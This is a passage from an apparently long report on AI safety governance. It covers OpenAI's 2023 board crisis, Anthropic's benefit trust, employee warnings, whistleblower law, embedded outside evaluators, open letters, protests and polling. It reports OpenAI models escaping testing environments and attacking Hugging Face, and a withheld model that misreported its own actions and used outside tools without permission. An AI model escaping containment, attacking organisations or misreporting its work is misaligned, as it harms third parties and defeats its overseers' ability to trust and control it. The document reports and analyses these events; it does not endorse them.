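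The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, and no court overturned their vote, but they could not make anyone work for the person they chose. Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. The crisis threatened a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and held rights to its technology, so staff who moved there could have carried on much the same work. The directors could have held out only by accepting that the company might collapse. Sutskever testified that Toner had told executives a collapse could be consistent with OpenAI's mission.

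The board might have done better with more preparation. The directors gave staff almost no examples of what Altman had done wrong, and they had no lasting successor or understanding with Microsoft. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some employees to stay, but it would not have changed the value of their shares or where else they could work.

The role of safety in the dismissal is also disputed. WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said two months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. These accounts are compatible, since directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust the chief executive's information.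 The result was probably worse for the AI safety community than if the board had never voted to dismiss Altman, because the community lost its closest allies on the board and Altman returned in a stronger position.

Public officials were later more successful in defending the nonprofit's authority. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed in practice. Under the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. These powers are broad, but a board that used them against the wishes of most staff could face the same threat as in 2023.

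### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In September 2023, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an attempt at a safer form of outside control. The trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they could elect was to rise in stages from one of five to three of five as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic chose the first trustees, including Christiano, and trustees elect their successors.

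The trustees do not vote on whether to train or release a model. If they thought Anthropic was being reckless, they would have to elect directors who agreed with them, and those directors would have to overrule or replace the chief executive. Before 2026, Anthropic's board had to consult the trustees when it changed the company's scaling policy but did not need their consent, so the trustees had no direct way to keep the promise to pause.

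The trustees are known to have used their power only to appoint directors, not to remove one or reverse a decision by management. They chose their first director, Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, in May 2024, and added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. Both had long experience of running technology companies, and neither was a safety specialist. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy left the board when Kreps joined, so the AI safety community lost a seat.

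Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. A large enough majority of shareholders can change its rules without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic had not published how large that majority must be. Anthropic replies that the required majority rises as the trustees gain power, and that it is sensible to have some way to correct a failed experiment. Nobody can know whether the Trust has real power until the trustees and shareholders disagree. Even if their legal position were secure, the trustees would have to persuade Anthropic's staff and the companies that supply its computing power.

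### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

Researchers who lead a safety team have no vote on the company's direction, but they can do a lot if managers give them enough people and computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over those four years.

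OpenAI's promise was large but vague. It could mean a fifth of the company's machines for the whole period, or a fifth of a fixed amount of computing, spread over the period. It also covered only the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that capacity later quadrupled, a fifth of the old capacity would be only a twentieth of the new.

The team published its best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that December. A small model stood in for human supervisors, and a much stronger one for the superhuman system. The team trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which made many mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, better than its supervisor but worse than if it had been trained on correct labels.

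In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. He had interviewed about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They may have had reasons to be disappointed in OpenAI, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

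Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, and Leike resigned within hours. OpenAI dissolved their team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. Several other safety-minded employees left that year. In October, Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI closed the group he led, which had advised the company on readiness for human-level AI.

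Resigning may have influenced OpenAI more than asking for processors had. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee eleven days after Leike explained his resignation, but it announced the committee together with the start of training for a new flagship model, so it may have wanted one anyway. Altman was at first a member of the committee, which would judge his own company's safety, but he left it in September 2024, and it gained the authority to delay releases. The committee did not restore the team's computing power or bring back the people who had left.

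### Warnings that executives did not act on

Most employees have no board vote or budget and can only tell their managers what worries them. In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests meant to show the models' capabilities and keep them secure. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times, which saw the emails, reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026) that, according to the two employees, OpenAI added no security protocols in response. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

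The emails are strong evidence of what the employees said and how the executives answered. The only evidence that nothing changed afterwards is the word of two people whom OpenAI had not authorised to speak. The monitoring the employees wanted might not have prevented the attacks, though it would probably have improved the odds of noticing them early.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) gives a fuller account, in Chinese, of the Times report. The two employees said that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing, including weak monitoring and flaws in the company's everyday security software. Each time, managers either ignored the concern or acted on it very slowly. Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions on security, while Altman was not closely involved. The employees had therefore warned people senior enough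 to act, but this did not change the decision.

Outside researchers met similar resistance. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI's systems, which could have exposed all of the staff's internal Slack messages. OpenAI first objected to how the researchers had tested the flaw, but Stuckey later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose ChatGPT users' private chats on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle got no response through the official channel and had to contact Stuckey and other people he knew at OpenAI before engineers fixed the flaw.

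Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said that it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development while it strengthened safeguards around research and testing.

Another set of warnings concerned theft and spying. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people who said some OpenAI employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They took their complaints to top managers and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Their main worry was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many unrelated projects, because the company kept most of its code in one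 shared repository. Its size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

OpenAI disputes part of this. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. Its spokeswoman Elana Widmann said the company's recent actions show its security programme working. One of Reuters' sources said the executive Thibault Sottiaux had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. This was a large response, but it came years after the first complaints. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, but that case came too late to have prompted the move.

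OpenAI listened to its researchers in September 2026, when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

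Several things may explain why these concerns changed the company's decision when the earlier emails had not. Jain's team could point to measured results from tests that were already part of the release process, while the two employees had criticised the tests themselves. A model that misleads its users is also a worse product. Above all, the attacks had already happened and OpenAI had paused training of its strongest models that month, so ignoring the researchers had become much riskier.

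### Protection for people who speak up

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers included a promise not to disparage the company, and departing employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper reported on these terms in *Vox* in May 2024, just after the Superalignment team disbanded. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that spring, had refused to sign even though he expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and OpenAI released most former employees from it within days.

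On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of the thirteen from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal. They asked companies to make four commitments:

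- not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risk;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a qualified independent body;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

California has since turned part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk narrowly, as roughly a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These employees may report the danger even if the company has broken no law, which addresses the letter's main complaint. The largest developers must also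 run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform directors and officers at least every quarter.

The law leaves large gaps. Its new protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act, but not when they go to a newspaper. The law would probably have protected OpenAI's two employees for their emails if they held such jobs and reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic, but it would not have protected them for speaking to The New York Times. It also does not require executives to follow a whistleblower's recommendations. The quarterly reports could still have helped by alerting the board to the employees' warning before the attacks.

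European law protects a wider group of people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act, and it protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It can also protect people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it only protects people who report a breach of the law, which is the problem the letter's signatories described. In Washington, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover reports of security weaknesses and serious dangers across the industry.

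Within two years, California law required companies to do much of what the signatories had asked. Piper's reporting and the resignations had added to the pressure from their letter. The letter's demand for a right to go public has had the least success.

### Evaluators with a desk in the company

An outside evaluator does not depend on the company for a salary or shares, so it may find it easier to deliver bad news. For most of this period, though, evaluators depended on companies for information and permission to publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post.

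Evaluators had already made some progress. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial in which METR assessed the danger from AI agents inside the companies. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. With such a statement, readers can learn whether missing passages matter without learning what was in them.

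Outside review can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version broadly as METR had described. According to its updated review (METR 2026), METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is influence over the wording of a report, and it is much harder to tell whether it altered any decision about a model.

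In September 2026 Amodei promised to give evaluators continuous access like an employee's. That month Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a six-member team from METR, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its findings and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

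OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. For METR, this is a clear improvement on its June terms, which required OpenAI to approve its text.

| | METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 |
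|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One model, through an online connection | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Needed company approval | No company veto | Independent, but OpenAI may ask for delays |
| Redaction | Part of the company's approval | Narrow, at Anthropic's demand | Confidential information, at OpenAI's demand |

The power to redact matters even when a company uses it honestly. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with what METR had read in the private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's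 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was accurate but made the result sound further from two than it was. A doubling matters because it is part of the test for mandatory outside review in Anthropic's scaling policy. Readers learned of the difference between the versions only because an outsider had seen both and could publish a comparison.

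Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would bar people with ties that close.

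These objections are strongest on authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and their agency can order it to stop a dangerous practice. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, though having to explain this in public gives METR some protection. Evaluators who want to keep their access also have a reason to avoid conflict with the company. The law does not settle what they may see, either. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for access or reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years.

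The role Amodei described is to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training, but not to stop a release. OpenAI's published terms likewise cover what its assessors can examine and publish, and leave the power to halt a model with the company and its Safety and Security Committee. If METR concluded that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, it could warn the executives and then the public, but the executives and the board would still decide whether to release it.

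## Open letters, protests and public opinion

An employee or evaluator whose warning fails inside a company can still take it to the public. Since 2023, the AI safety community has made its case publicly through open letters, street protests and, more recently, videos by popular YouTube creators. Campaigners hope that executives and officials will find voters harder to ignore than private memos.

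### From signatures to decisions

An open letter has no legal force, so its organisers rely on famous signatories to attract press coverage. The coverage draws attention to AI risk, and officials then put it on their agenda. What they decide to do may not be what the signatories wanted.

Organisers have had little trouble getting media coverage, but its effect on the public is harder to establish. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Two famous open letters appeared between those polls, but millions of people also first tried ChatGPT in that period. By 2025 the share was 50 percent. Pew's question also measures how people feel about AI when asked, not how often they think about it on their own.

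### Four public statements

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the two letters on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

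Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act wrote in April that they agreed with the letter's core message, and they called for a world summit on AI. The letter helped set the agenda, but it did not bring about the pause that its signatories had requested.

That May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, instead published a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four Anthropic leaders among the signatories, including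 Dario Amodei. The company leaders could sign easily because the statement did not require their companies to do anything.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that his government was looking at the statement very carefully. A week later he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September. However, Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, so it probably strengthened an interest he already had.

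In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more specific request, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be safe, and strong public support for building it. By the end of the month the institute had counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates. Russell, quoted by The Daily Beast, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, did not sign this one. No government has adopted the ban.

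Leaders of frontier companies signed only the statement that did not commit them to any action. Organisers can therefore attract more powerful signatories with a vaguer request, but it gives officials less to adopt.

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, while using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", but does not request any policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories ranged from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement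 that wants AI built as fast as possible.

About 430 people had signed the statement by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). Five days later there were more than 1,000, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, the most in history. The statement may have put off some investors, but plenty of others bought shares. Its effect on people choosing where to work may be larger, but would take longer to show. Anthropic paused general releases twelve days after the statement, but the signatories had not asked it to.

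### The surge of attention in September 2026

The greatest public attention so far followed warnings from people who worked at the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's models had just attacked Hugging Face, and Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

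On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Within a week the post had 170 million views, according to a screenshot in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Attention grew further when the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026).

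President Trump hosted the companies on 29 September and published an accord that six of them had signed. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. They include internal and external reviews, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Scripps News, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

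The accord came only twenty days after Coxon's post, so public attention may well have hastened it. But the attack on Hugging Face and the executives' own calls for a slowdown also added pressure for one. The accord provides for reviews of AI development but no way to limit its speed, so it fell well short of a slowdown.

The attention also brought opposition. Accounts on X accused people who warned about AI of joining a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist causes. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups were spreading these claims, which had gained ground in the White House. Johnston is a party to the dispute, but the reaction fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that a strong push for change in Washington usually brings out strong opponents.

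Other critics suspected that companies were exaggerating the danger to advertise their products or to get rules that would shut out competitors. In response, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, though the rules they propose may still be self-interested.

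### Protest groups and YouTube campaigns

The best-known protest group, PauseAI, campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI is more confrontational, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike, including Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He told the news site Transformer that a one-day protest would not put pressure on a company.

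Protests have been small. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched on Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Transformer. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". PauseAI is also short of money. It disclosed in its fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that it had funds only until October, although its local chapters mostly support themselves.

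Protest can also damage a cause. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat reportedly made by a Stop AI activist. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence after the lockdown, and PauseAI did so again after the attack.

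Researchers who study protest call a movement's most confrontational members its radical flank. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that this flank can draw attention that helps the whole movement, but can also disgrace it by turning violent. Her example of a helpful flank is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the protests, but her group concluded from its research that they made home insulation a much more prominent issue. More moderate groups then won policy changes. No AI protest has yet had a comparable result.

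The campaign group ControlAI has reached far more people on YouTube through videos it paid for than through its own channel. The videos on its channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An episode of the popular series *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

Team Human's *#TeamHuman* campaign, launched in autumn 2026, tries to turn online creators' audiences into political pressure. It asks people to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators who support the campaign have more than 300 million subscribers combined, over a quarter of whom follow the engineer Mark Rober. That total overstates the campaign's support, because many people subscribe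 to several of these channels and few subscribers will sign.

A large audience is also of little use if the message is unclear. In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, with plans to advertise in cinemas and outdoors in New York. The forum post *rcc's Shortform* (2026) objected that the campaign's video did not define "superintelligence" or explain why it would kill anyone. Viewers might confuse the word with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI.

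### What the polls measure

In polls, most people agree with AI safety advocates about pausing AI development. Team Human cites a poll from September 2026 in which 68 percent of American voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In April 2023, YouGov found 69 percent support for a six-month pause. The questions differed, so the polls cannot show whether opinion has changed, but they show that majority support existed for more than three years without producing a pause.

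The wording of a question can make agreement easy. In a poll published by the organisers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 77 percent agreed that AI must stay under human control, while 11 percent preferred to give it more independence for the sake of speed and scale. People who expect a catastrophe and people who just want an off switch would both choose the first answer, and they did not have to say what they would give up for human control.

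Pollsters measure an issue's salience by asking an open question, such as what the most important problem facing the country is, without listing possible answers. Huge majorities can express concern about an issue when asked about it directly, even if hardly anyone names it in response to the open question. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, thinks AI is such an issue. He writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that it is not yet extremely important to them.

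People who dislike AI also mostly worry about things other than extinction. An NBC News poll found that American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll about AI concerns, existential risk came last in every demographic group, Transformer reports. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. That poll predates the surge of September 2026, which may have changed the order.

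A legislator might vote against the majority of her voters if the minority are more likely to change their votes over the issue. Suppose she has 200,000 voters. Seventy percent support a pause on advanced AI, but only 1 percent of these supporters, or 1,400 people, would change their vote over it. Another 15 percent oppose a pause because they work in technology or own shares in it, and 10 percent of these opponents, or 3,000 people, would change their vote. She would get 1,600 more votes by opposing the pause than by supporting it, even before counting the effect of campaign money.

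Voters also need to know whom to reward or blame. A family living next to a planned data centre can find out which council will decide on it and when, and a parent whose child has become attached to a chatbot can name the company. But someone who fears superintelligence often has no vote to watch and no candidate who differs from the others on it. Wiblin argues that advocates can still gain from putting warnings on record before most voters care, because politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about.

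### Whether to broaden the movement

Some advocates think the way to raise the salience of AI risk is to join forces with people who already have a grievance against AI companies. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and political power without allies. He expects hundreds of people to come to a protest about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres, but not to one about extinction. He attributes all these complaints to investors and executives holding too much power without being accountable to anyone.

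Several organisations already work this way. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) started a campaign about safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare in five American states, initially investing six to seven figures in each. The teachers' union AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Christian groups and the Progressive Democrats of America all support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The campaign group Ekō promotes the declaration with warnings about children, spying and energy bills. Ekō's page *The Human Statement* shows 340,000 signatures towards a target of one million.

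Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes a popular movement of this kind. He thinks the AI safety community's main assets are its expert credibility and broad but vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both. He also thinks it might win a moratorium on data centres or a child safety law but drop extinction from its demands. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that passionate allies who understand the problem poorly would take over. He cites data centres' water use as an issue on which the two groups cannot agree.

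Others worry that AI risk will become a partisan issue. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* gives the example of climate change, on which about half of the American public became more sceptical as the scientific evidence grew stronger. PauseAI's US branch shares this worry and tries to keep its message bipartisan. The accusations of left-wing bias after Coxon's resignation suggest that the risk is real. They also suggest that avoiding left-wing topics does not prevent such accusations, since Coxon had written about extinction, not jobs or inequality.

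In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks her colleagues exaggerate the danger of involving the public. She argues that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little, and that a badly designed rule would often just slow AI down, which she would welcome. Her argument is convincing only if bad rules do slow AI down, but a law on data centres' water use, for example, might satisfy voters without restricting the most dangerous research.

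Advocates can recruit people with different concerns while keeping to a single request. Team Human's supporters include one creator who signed because AI models had hacked a company, another who wants to protect the environment and a third who is worried about misinformation, but all of them signed the same call for a slowdown. PauseAI welcomes people with any concern about AI if they agree with its proposals. This avoids much of the dilution Leicht fears. A politician could still give the coalition's largest group what it wants and ignore the rest, so the organisers would have to refuse a lesser concession.

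### Awareness without a proposal

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2023 that raising awareness can backfire if advocates have no concrete proposals, because alarmed officials who want to do something may adopt a bad plan or lose interest. He saw an example in the spring of that year, when progress in AI created a great deal of political will without advocates having to work for it, and the best the AI safety community could do with it was push for a "deeply flawed" six-month pause.

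In a later survey of AI safety experts, he criticised the community for relying too much on fundraising and back-room deals, which can look to outsiders like an attempt to gain power.

One reply at the time was that laws are often vague and regulators work out the details after they pass. On this view, the community also lacked relationships with the people who mattered, and a better proposal alone would not have been enough. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that the main obstacle is now low awareness rather than a shortage of ideas. By his count, 40 current members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

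Segerie's reply is strongest on the risks from current AI and its near successors, for which proposals include outside testing, incident reports and better security. He concedes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Proposals for an international slowdown are also less complete. Team Human wants governments to track AI chips and create a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for help building the tools for a slowdown because these did not yet exist.

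## Meetings with lawmakers, ministers and international bodies

Advocates put their proposals to people who can adopt them by asking for meetings, sending memos and answering public consultations. Political scientists have tested how people get meetings with politicians and how much one conversation changes someone's views, though not in AI policy.

### Who gets a meeting, and what one conversation changes

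Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested access to the US Congress in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all campaign donors, about co-sponsoring a bill. The group told a random third of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents.

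In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, offices that expected constituents made the lawmaker or chief of staff available 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for offices that expected donors. When other senior staff were included, the figures were 5.5 and 18.8 percent. The group chose at random which offices would expect donors, so the visitors' other connections cannot explain the gap. But few offices in either group offered anyone senior, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the experiment did not measure how lawmakers voted.

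The finding applies best to politicians who need donations. Ministers' advisers and UN officials have no campaigns to fund, so advocates have to offer them something else, such as expertise or help with their current work.

One conversation may also change very little. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman describe experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, canvassers who only gave arguments had no measurable effect. Those who also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. They had earlier combined 49 field experiments on American general elections, and their best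 estimate was that campaign contact has no effect on which candidate people choose.

Segerie cites the 0.08 figure in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He concludes that a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, will achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same warning repeatedly from independent people. The research is good reason to expect little from one meeting, but it doesn't show that repetition works, because the experiments tested single conversations.

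Officials also differ from voters in that they can act on useful information without changing their deeper attitudes. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a random half of state representatives. Those who received them were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. CeSIA uses polls in a similar way. It commissioned one in which French people supported, by nine to one, "red lines" for AI, meaning limits that no developer or user may cross. Segerie uses the result to assure political advisers that they can support such limits without political risk.

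### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, the group that sponsors YouTube videos about AI risk, began emailing British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts among them. By mid-May 2025 its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez had briefed more than 70 lawmakers, she writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third were MPs, and the rest were in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She first looked for lawmakers interested in AI, but this was slow, and writing to others without an introduction worked better than she expected. Many lawmakers valued a 45-minute briefing because they and their staff had little capacity to research the subject.

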